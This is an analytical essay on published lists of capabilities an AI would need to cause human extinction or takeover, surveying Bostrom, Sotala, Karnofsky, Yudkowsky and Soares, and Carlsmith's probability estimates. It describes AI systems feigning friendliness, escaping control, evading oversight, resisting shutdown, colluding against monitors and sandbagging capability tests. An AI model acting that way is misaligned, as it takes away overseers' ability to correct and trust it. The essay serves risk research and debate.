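# Listing the capabilities an AI would need to cause human extinction, and whether the lists help risk planning

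## What a list of prerequisite capabilities is and what it can show

A prerequisite capability is something an AI system must be able to do before it could cause a particular disaster. Since 2014, philosophers, AI companies, research institutes and expert panels have published lists of these capabilities, mostly for two disasters, an AI killing everyone or an AI taking control of human affairs. The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted accusations that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The posts were seen by more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. News organisations then tried to explain how AI could cause such a disaster, including Axios in *Here's how AI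 could kill us all* and ABC News in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Coxon admitted that specific scenarios were very hard to convey, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne dismissed the doomsday arguments as "sci-fi".

A list of prerequisites lets people argue about such scenarios without having to believe any one story. Its author starts with a fixed outcome and a threat model, which is an account of who or what acts, how, and what would have to be true for the harm to happen. The author then works out which abilities the AI would need and checks which of them real systems have. Axios published a short version, listing what today's AI is still not good enough at: making and following long plans on its own, concealing what it does, evading human supervision, getting into important real-world systems, and staying on when people try to switch it off.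 Such a list gives people something they can test, such as whether a system hides its actions, which a story about the future does not.

### Which outcome the list is about

People who argue about "doom" often mean different outcomes, and the capabilities an AI would need depend on which outcome is meant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. In human extinction, no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. In an irreversible collapse of civilisation, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they no longer have meaningful influence over where civilisation goes or any realistic way to regain it. All three are existential catastrophes, the usual term for events that permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential.

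Takeover is an event in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes. It could lead to any of the three endpoints, or people could reverse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines the related term "loss of control" as covering scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even if regaining control is impossible, humanity might not go extinct and could instead be sidelined indefinitely.

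Loss of control can also be passive. People could hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody can take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts this as loss of control, alongside scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine human control. The loss-of-control section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on active scenarios. An AI that people gladly put in charge does not need to hide anything or resist shutdown, so a list built around those abilities would not cover passive loss of control.

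Extinction needs an argument of its own because people are numerous, live in very different places and adapt. A disaster that killed 99 percent of eight billion people would leave 80 million alive. A team at the research institute RAND started from the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out, as its leader Michael Vermeer described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a looser standard and includes events that kill "almost all" humans, which are not extinctions under the strict definition.

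Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a case for extinction through catastrophe has to show that an AI-related hazard has real effects, that the effects spread, that attempts to intervene fail, that a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and that survival and recovery then fail too. They insist that each step needs separate evidence. A cyberattack that blacked out a continent would support the early steps but not the last one.

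They also write the end of the chain as a product:

P(catastrophe, then existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Here Q is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent endpoint, given that the catastrophe happens. They give no numbers, but invented ones show why Q matters. Suppose two people agree that the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe is 10 percent. One thinks Q is 95 percent and gets 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. The other thinks Q is 50 percent and gets 5 percent. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten only because they disagree about survival and recovery, so no test of an AI system's planning ability would settle the disagreement. The product also leaves out existential outcomes that happen without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment, which a full estimate has to add separately.

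### Capability, propensity and access

An experienced bookkeeper at a small firm knows how to move the firm's money into her own account, which is a capability. Whether she would ever do it is a matter of propensity. Whether she can do it on a given afternoon depends on access, such as whether she has the passwords and whether the bank requires a second signature. An accounting exam would measure her capability but not her propensity. Requiring a second signature protects the firm even if the owner has misjudged her character.

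The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same division, listing three factors that must all be present for an active loss of control. The AI must have sufficient capabilities, it must tend to use them in harmful ways, and people must deploy it where it has or can gain the access and opportunity to cause harm. To illustrate access, the report compares an AI system that can use cloud computing infrastructure, and so has opportunities to create new computing resources for itself, with a customer service chatbot that has no such opportunities. The underlying model, meaning the trained program inside the system, could be the same in both.

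*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the study of propensity as asking how often, and why, AI systems use whatever control-undermining abilities they have. European rules have begun to make the same distinction between propensity and capability. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice expects AI companies to examine a model's capabilities, its propensities and its "affordances", which are roughly what its surroundings let it do.

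In practice the three are harder to separate than in the bookkeeper example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* itself has a table of seven "proposed capabilities" relevant to loss of control, and it defines two of them, deception and oversight evasion, as behaviours. But a behaviour is what a system does, and a system might be able to deceive without ever doing so. Anyone who marks "deception" as present on such a list should know whether the model deceived when told to or did so unprompted.

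Access poses a different problem, because some capabilities can create it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even a system with only a text window has indirect influence if people act on its advice. A list that presents access as fixed by the developer, and persuasion as an unrelated skill, will therefore understate what a persuasive system can do.

### What a necessary list can prove, and what only a sufficient one can

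Suppose a system must be able to do A, B and C to bring about some outcome X, and tests show that it can do A and B but not C. Then it cannot bring about X. This conclusion holds even if the list of requirements leaves out D and E, which X also requires, because lacking one requirement is enough to rule X out. But the conclusion does not follow if X can happen without C.

If another system passes all three tests, that does not show it could bring about X, because X may also require D, which nobody has tested for. The result is still some evidence that it could, because each capability a system acquires removes an obstacle. How much the result should raise anyone's estimate depends on how many unlisted obstacles remain, which can't be learned from the list.

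Showing that a system is dangerous requires a sufficient list, meaning that X follows whenever A, B, C and D all hold. Mistakes in a sufficient list have the opposite effect from mistakes in a necessary one. If the list omits a requirement, it no longer shows that the system is dangerous, whereas an unnecessary item only delays the warning.

Sufficient lists are very hard to write, partly because they have to describe the world as well as the machine. Sienicki and Sienicki show how much goes in. They name five dimensions for an AI acting on its own: capability, autonomy (how far it acts without approval), access, persistence (how long its activity continues) and strategic competence (how well it copes with opponents who respond). To get from there to a risk they add two more terms, the divergence between what the system does and what its designers intended, and the weakness of the safeguards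 around it:

risk score = f(capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, divergence, weakness of safeguards)

They do not specify the function f or give any of the terms a scale. They also state that the properties they associate with autonomous danger are neither a universal checklist nor sufficient for catastrophe. Nobody could therefore use the formula to find out whether a given system is dangerous, though it does list things to look into. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly reports no agreement on what combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require.

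A list of necessary capabilities has its own weakness, because each capability is usually necessary for only one route to the outcome. If an AI could cause X either with capabilities A and B or with C and D, a system that lacks A may still cause X with C and D. To show that a system can't cause X, a tester has to find that it lacks at least one required capability for every route.

Critch and Tsimerman sort the routes to extinction by who, if anyone, intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself, with a fifth class for deaths that nobody intended. They observe that human survival requires preventing all five, which they rightly call a tautology. It still matters for capability lists, because in the routes where humans intend the harm, the AI needs no harmful propensity of its own and perhaps very little autonomy. Evidence that a system shows no tendency to undermine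 human control could therefore be a good reason to set aside scenarios where the AI intends the killing, but it has no bearing on those where states, institutions or individuals do.

### The arithmetic of conditions and routes

Most people who use these lists do not claim certainty about any item, so they multiply probabilities. Suppose a route to X has four conditions, each with a 50 percent chance of holding, and that they are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't affect the odds of the others. The chance that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. Each additional uncertain condition lowers the chance further, and a fifth with the same odds would bring it down to about 3 percent.

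This result depends heavily on the assumption that the conditions are independent. If a single underlying skill drives all four, so that they hold together or fail together, the chance of all four is 50 percent, eight times as high. In every case, the chance of all four is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given A and B, and so on. For AI capabilities, those later factors may well be high. A system that has become good at carrying out long plans despite obstacles has probably become better at getting around oversight too. An author can also halve the answer without learning anything about the world, by splitting one condition into two and giving each half the original 50 percent.

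Alternative routes, by contrast, raise the overall probability. If there are five independent routes, each with the 6.25 percent chance just computed, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9375 to the fifth power, or about 72 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 28 percent. A critic may therefore be right that one particular scenario is very unlikely, and the total risk may still be worrying.

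The value of testing changes if all five routes share one of their four conditions and the other three are particular to each route. The chance that at least one route succeeds hardly changes, at 0.5 × (1 − 0.875⁵), or about 24 percent. But a test showing that a condition particular to one route is absent lowers that total only to about 21 percent, while a test showing that the shared condition is absent lowers it to zero. On this reasoning, the most useful item on any list is one that every route needs, if there is one. Critch and Tsimerman's division gives some reason to doubt that a harmful propensity in the AI could be that item.

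### Comparing a list with real systems

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a given kind of task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. Necessary lists are useful mainly when a model fails such a test, so it matters a great deal whether the failure means that the model could not do the task. A model that can do a task may still fail the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would bring restrictions on their deployment. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evaluators should often assess the complete deployed system, with its memory, tools and credentials, because a model that fails with only a text window may succeed when it can run software.

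One measurement turns up in nearly every recent discussion of whether AI can carry out long plans. The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives estimates from over a hundred software tasks; METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. Human experts do the tasks first, to establish how long each one takes. The evaluators then run the AI on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time *t*:

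P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The fit supplies *a* and *b*, and the horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses one half, which happens when log *t* equals *a*/*b*. A horizon of four hours means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the AI may finish them in minutes.

How impressive a given horizon is depends on the threat model. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each such task, and the outcomes are independent. A plan that requires three of these tasks to succeed at the first attempt has a 12.5 percent chance of working. If the system needs only one success in three attempts, and failed attempts have no consequences, the chance is 87.5 percent. The 80 percent horizon that METR also publishes is the better guide for plans in which a single failure would alert the people watching.

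## Bostrom's six "superpowers" and the later claim that no list is needed

The best-known early list comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about AI systems far more intelligent than people. In one chapter, Bostrom considers which skills would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. He picks out six and calls an AI's mastery of any one a "superpower". Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence 8* (2014).

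| Skill | What it would give an AI seeking control |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | A way to make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Progress towards distant goals in spite of opposition |
| Social manipulation | Human support, influence over what people do, and a way out of their control |
| Hacking | Stolen hardware, money and infrastructure, and another way out of human control |
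| Technology research | Military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Money to pay for everything else |

An AI has a hacking superpower only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of the world's civilisation combined. A program that beat every individual hacker would not qualify if the world's security engineers, working together, could match it. Because each superpower is defined by comparison, an AI could also lose one without changing, if its opponents improved.

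Bostrom did not think an AI would need all six superpowers at the start. An AI with strong AI research skills, for example, could build the social skills it lacked. As an invented example, suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of reaching each superpower, independently of the others. If it must reach each one separately, its chance of getting all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. If any one of them leads to the other five, its chance is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98.4 percent.

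Some skills are probably easier than others to convert into other skills. An AI that is good at AI research can work directly on software, including its own, whereas wealth is useful only while other people honour it. One member of Grace's reading group worried about an AI that made trillions of dollars by trading. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before tolerating that much dominance by a single actor.

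Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that becomes more and more helpful in improving itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, which sets off an intelligence explosion, and it may acquire any superpowers it still lacks. Next it secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and escapes human control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Because a takeover might not involve this killing, the six superpowers are a list of skills for takeover, with extinction as one possible outcome.

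### The advantage that the scenario assumes

In this story, an AI waits until it can reach what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources big enough for "complete world domination". Waiting makes sense because an early attempt could fail and expose the AI. The story depends on the assumption that one system can get so far ahead of everyone else that nobody can stop it.

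Bostrom supported this partly with human history. A fairly small increase in brain size and complexity separated people from other apes, and people came to dominate the planet. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, objected that a much larger increase in brain size came earlier in evolution and brought no comparable power. Bostrom also compared the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants are presumably cleverer than mice but do not rule over them.

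Members of the reading group suggested that human power came from culture (language, writing and knowledge that accumulates over generations) and that raw intelligence alone does not produce such power. This weakens the historical argument, but it is not very reassuring about AI, because an AI trained on human writing starts with a large share of that culture.

Another of Bostrom's thresholds concerns a patient, careful and internally united agent with no opponents. He concluded that human intelligence is already enough for such an agent to eventually take over much of the reachable universe. On his account, then, an AI needs superpowers mainly to beat opponents, and how much it needs depends on how well those opponents defend themselves.

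### Lowering the bar

Kaj Sotala built on that dependence in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), a book chapter that he also summarised in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). He reasoned that people worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have the abilities needed for a takeover, so an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying, even if it were mediocre at everything else. He called them crucial capabilities and concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, though he said others no doubt exist.

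Sotala did not set a fixed threshold for a crucial capability, because the level that is dangerous depends on the defences it meets. He also pointed out that human-level intelligence is already enough to do enormous damage. His example was a person authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal, who could start a world war almost entirely because of that access.

Sotala also defined a major strategic advantage as a level of capability sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counted a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An AI would need much less capability to reach this threshold than to cause extinction, since ten million people are about one in 800 of those now alive. He connected such a catastrophe to extinction through what he called global turbulence, in which a first disaster weakens institutions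 and makes coordination harder, so that a later AI project fails even more badly. That worry is reasonable, but the later failure would still need a separate argument.

Sotala's point about timing is more damaging to Bostrom's scenario. To illustrate his reasoning with made-up numbers, suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of succeeding if it acts today and a 60 percent chance if it prepares for another year. Without rivals, it should wait. But if it expects a 95 percent chance that a rival AI will move first and shut it out, waiting gives it only a 3 percent chance of success (0.05 × 0.60), so it should act today. A system might therefore act long before it had a decisive advantage, and evidence that an attempt would probably fail does not show that no system would make one.

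He also questioned whether an AI would need the hacking and manipulation skills on Bostrom's list to escape. Developers might release it voluntarily because of competitive pressure, for criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or because they trusted it. A company might also keep an AI officially as an adviser, but find that nobody wanted to risk their job by going against advice that had never been wrong.

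Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, started from effects on the world rather than from intelligence. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. They argue that AI could reach this point without human-level or fully general intelligence, and they name three classes of capability that might be enough:

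- technological autonomy, meaning that a system outperforms the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in new research and engineering
- replication speed, meaning that systems copy themselves and use up physical resources too quickly for people to intervene
- social acumen, meaning the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources

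They illustrate replication with a virus that kills a much larger organism. The virus only has to get past the immune system, and it is not more intelligent than its host in any natural sense.

Critch and Krueger's list is shorter than Bostrom's, but it is not clearly easier to satisfy. Technological autonomy is close to his technology research superpower, and both are defined by comparison with everyone else's combined efforts. Social acumen is close to social manipulation. Critch and Krueger reduce the range of abilities an AI needs more than the strength of those abilities. Replication speed differs most from Bostrom's superpowers, since it requires no particular insight into people or science.

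Critch and Krueger base their argument from prepotence to extinction on the narrow conditions humans need to live. People need particular ranges of temperature, air pressure and radiation, as well as oxygen, water and complex food, while machines can operate without most of these. They write that any one way of making the Earth unlivable is unlikely, but that there are many ways. They compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would most likely be deadly to people. They accept that an AI people build would not be arbitrary, and say that the odds depend on how much effort humanity puts into constraining what gets built.

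Holden Karnofsky lowered the bar in yet another way in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed AI systems that could do only what a person working remotely at a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could reuse the training hardware to run many copies:

number of copies = computing power used for training / computing power needed to run one copy

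Karnofsky used estimates from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the first such system would arrive around 2036. He estimated that several hundred million copies could then run for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. In this argument, the AIs' superiority over civilisation comes from their numbers. Karnofsky explicitly assumed that the copies would coordinate against people, so his estimate of what they could do is not evidence that they would do it.

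### Predicting the winner without the moves

All these authors, like the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with his three required properties, name abilities that somebody could look for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They define superintelligence as a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and they do not claim that any such system existed when they wrote. The book includes a long story about a takeover by a fictional AI called Sable, but the argument does not depend on events following that story.

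The book's online supplement explains why in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, using the chess program Stockfish as an example. People who play worse than Stockfish can't predict its moves, because that would require playing at least as well, but they can predict that it will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a smarter AI's actions are likewise harder to predict, but it is easier to predict that the AI will get what it is aiming for.

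The logic is sound as far as it goes. The chance that Stockfish wins is a sum over all the games that could happen:

P(win) = Σ P(game) × w(game)

Here w is 1 for games that Stockfish wins and 0 for the rest. Each game may be extremely improbable, but the sum can still be close to 1 because Stockfish wins nearly all of the likelier games. Similarly, a critic who shows that one takeover story is far-fetched has shown only that one term in such a sum is small. Critics of RAND's 2025 extinction study made the related objection that its analysts were trying to predict what a superintelligence would do.

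But the formula does not explain why nearly all the games end the same way. In chess, people know this from results. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, gives a rating of 3549 for the program's version 14 and 2853 for the top human player, Magnus Carlsen. The standard rating formula turns the gap into an expected score for the weaker player, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(696/400)) ≈ 0.018

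So Carlsen should score just under 2 percent, which we can work out from the ratings without predicting any moves. The ratings are based on many past games played under the same rules, but no such record exists for conflicts between superintelligent machines and humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to argue from the sources of an AI's advantage. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarizes their reasons: a superintelligence could find strategies that rely on science people do not yet have, think thousands of times faster, remember more, copy itself in minutes and avoid some human irrationality. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of the supplement, they add that strong superiority in one or two dimensions may be enough, since groups of people have often exploited fairly small advantages in science, technology and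 planning. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* offers some support by describing positions that the chess program misjudges, even though it beats every human.

The analogy also depends on knowing the player's goal. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky explained that he could predict the outcome of a game by the chess champion Garry Kasparov because he knew what Kasparov was trying to achieve. He and Soares think nobody will know what a superintelligence is aiming for, so they add the claim that almost any goal it might have would be bad for people. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart systems would rearrange the world for their own purposes, "and we die as a side effect". Stockfish is evidence that a superintelligence would achieve its goals, but not that those goals would be incompatible with human survival.

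### How far chess resembles the world

Chess players normally start with equal pieces. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that even an unpractised human would beat a perfect player who had only a king and pawns. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee applies this to takeover: an AI acting on its own would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which would not want to give up their power.

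Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The modern army would win, but it would arrive with weapons already manufactured. Lee questions how an AI would get from knowing how to make such weapons to having them. That depends partly on the people who deploy AI systems, because they decide what resources the systems start with. Karnofsky expects companies to run AI systems in enormous numbers because it is profitable.

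Chess players also see the whole board and know all the rules, so a program can search ahead without running an experiment. Lee argues that living things, wars and elections are too complex for anyone, however intelligent, to predict in full, and that progress often has to wait for slow real-world tests. He points out that the book's authors say engineers cannot predict what their AI systems will do, because they grow the systems instead of designing them. Yet the authors also offer a "best wild guess" that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design living things. Lee sees no reason why intelligence should remove the unpredictability of living things but not that of AI systems.

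According to Kraus, they reply that a superintelligence would rely on simulations, learn far more from existing data, design its technology with wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could greatly speed things up, but doubts that it would make major inventions easy, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman. Nobody knows how much of the delay would remain. Lee's objection would matter little if it were days, but a delay of years would give people time to notice and respond.

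People normally play chess against a computer without the help of another, but Lee notes that a person who could copy the moves of a second Stockfish would have roughly an even chance. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory similarly argues that people in a conflict with AI would have AI tools of their own. Lee asks whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep the second-best AI on their side, and that AI systems might collude and leave humanity out. Karnofsky agrees that rival AI systems offer little protection if they are willing to coordinate, but Kraus thinks that even imperfect control over them might prevent widespread collusion. By this point the disagreement is about the propensities of many separate systems rather than intelligence, and people can study those propensities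 before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, thinks games mislead people about where power comes from. Games like chess reward strategic reasoning, but real power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get large numbers of people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, even though a Britain full of people like him built a global empire. Patel expects AI-run firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everybody. One reader replied that the skills of a physicist and a politician are separate only because different people have them, whereas thousands of copies of an AI could combine both and pursue a single goal. This answers the point about individual genius but is weaker on authority, which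 people grant and can sometimes take back.

Finally, chess opponents do not get years of warning. When Sable appears, it can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Kraus finds it implausible that its developer would still do no real safety testing and that the world would still have no meaningful AI regulation. He adds that visible disruptions on the way to superintelligence, such as job losses and deepfake scams, could alarm the public and push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alarm may grow but say that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim about politics that evidence about chess cannot support.

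### What could count as evidence

Some versions of the argument cannot be wrong, because they define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals. On that definition, the more intelligent side wins more or less automatically, and an AI that tried to take over and failed was not superintelligent. Patel remarks that the same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds a similar problem in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which it says uses three different conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measured along a single scale. If intelligence instead means something measurable beforehand, such as skill at science, then the claim that it brings overwhelming power could be false, and cases like Trevithick's are relevant evidence.

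In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about AI systems weaker than a superintelligence. The three run an AI company and open by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Most of their evidence concerns AI systems' motives. People use these systems in millions of situations and rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. This is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence could succeed if it tried.

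Barnett and colleagues also criticize the book's sharp line between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range in which people can find and correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to raising hostile dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, whether they grew quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

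Gradual progress would not by itself remove the danger, since there could still be a point beyond which a mistake is fatal, but it would make tests just below that point more informative. The supplement answers that any AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus replies that the supplement gives no clear reason to expect such an abrupt change.

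Evidence from weaker systems can still bear on parts of the argument. Researchers could measure how much laboratory time AI saves, test whether an AI with few resources beats better-supplied opponents who have AI help of their own, and check whether AI systems assigned to monitor one another collude. The chess analogy would look much worse if the more capable side kept losing to well-supplied opponents even as its lead in ability grew, and better if that lead let it keep winning with fewer and fewer resources. Yudkowsky and Soares could reject either result because it came from weaker systems, but they would then have to name a mechanism that makes stronger systems different.

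Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, argues that such details matter because slightly different takeover stories call for different research and policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. The treaty fits their argument, because someone who cannot say which ability will be fatal has little choice but to limit them all. Tighter laboratory security and close monitoring of AI systems could gain useful time if Lee is right that an AI would have to wait for slow experiments, but a superintelligence would find a way around both if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

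## Carlsmith's three properties and six-step argument

Yudkowsky and Soares's case is hard to check piece by piece because it does not depend on any particular ability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had earlier made an argument that people could check that way, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021). He describes three properties that would make an AI system worth worrying about, then gives six premises that lead from such systems to an existential catastrophe by 2070 and assigns a probability to each premise. He wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, which asked reviewers for their own probabilities.

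In the catastrophe Carlsmith describes, AI systems that people have lost control of permanently disempower nearly everyone. Extinction is one way this could happen, but he says an AI could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. His total covers all of these outcomes, so an estimate for extinction alone would be lower.

### What a dangerous system would have to be like

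Carlsmith's argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives survival as a simple case, since an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it exists and none after it stops existing. Carlsmith requires agentic planning and strategic awareness because a system without them would not act on this reasoning. He requires advanced capability because a weak system that did act on it would not be much of a threat.

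A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. These overlap with Bostrom's superpowers, but the threshold is much lower, because the system only has to outperform the best individual people, not the rest of civilisation combined. The system should be able to automate the tasks almost completely, though it may consist of many smaller systems working together.

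Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The Go-playing program AlphaGo qualifies, a thermostat does not, and a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request qualifies only if it chooses its words to promote some objective. The objectives don't have to be simple, long-term or constant, and the system doesn't need to be able to modify itself.

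A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world covers the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could describe, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails because its model covers only the Go board. A chatbot that answers both questions well has strategic awareness only if it also uses that knowledge when it makes plans.

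Carlsmith says he leaned towards conditions that are necessary for danger over sufficient ones. He had never heard of a good capability threshold that was both, and he doubts one exists. A system could have all three properties and still be fairly harmless. He also allows that a system lacking one of them might seek power in harmful ways, so the properties are only loosely necessary.

Nate Soares, who reviewed the paper years before he and Yudkowsky published their book, thinks agentic planning is a much easier condition to meet than Carlsmith does. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that any AI able to design something that works in the real world must already be directing its thinking towards an objective. If he is right, any AI that companies build to do difficult engineering will also plan. Carlsmith replied that such planning might not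 extend to seeking power. He suggested that squirrels hide nuts for the winter without taking other steps that would help them survive it, though he said he didn't know the science.

### The six premises

Carlsmith estimates each probability assuming that all the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply the probabilities. The short names in this table are not his.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
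|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Damage: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
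| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the alignment difficulty premise only 40 percent, although he thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances. The premise covers only the circumstances a system would actually meet, which developers can partly control. He also thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems unless a system deceived its testers.

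Carlsmith called his numbers unstable and subjective. His low and high guesses for every premise gave overall estimates from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that break one of the premises, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but it gives no new numbers for the individual premises.

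### Where capability enters the total

Other capability lists are meant to help answer whether AI systems that sought power could get enough of it, and most of that question falls under the disempowerment premise. Carlsmith lists eleven factors that would affect this, partly based on Bostrom's list. They include how well a system can hide what it is doing, get computing power and money, and use human labour. He says that getting power is far from trivial for a system that seeks it. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers might still lose to large organisations with good technology, including their own AI systems.

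The premise also depends on how people respond to serious failures. Governments might pass laws, companies might recall products, and countries might agree to ban certain systems. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power. He thinks corrections like these could be enough, but they could fail if AI improves too quickly, if safer systems are less competitive, or if dangerous systems behave well until they no longer need to.

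Multiplying the other five probabilities gives about 0.128, so the total is

P(existential catastrophe) ≈ 0.128 × P(disempowerment, given the earlier premises)

With Carlsmith's 40 percent for this premise, the overall estimate is 5.1 percent. With 20 percent it would be 2.6 percent, and with 80 percent it would be 10.3 percent. Even someone certain that power-seeking on this scale would end in disempowerment would get only 12.8 percent. To reach his revised figure of 10 percent by changing this premise alone, Carlsmith would have to raise it to about 78 percent.

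### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews, ten of them by named people. The reviewers included academic philosophers and AI risk researchers. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked only for rough subjective probabilities and warned that some of the claims were imprecise. The table leaves out the incentives and catastrophe premises.

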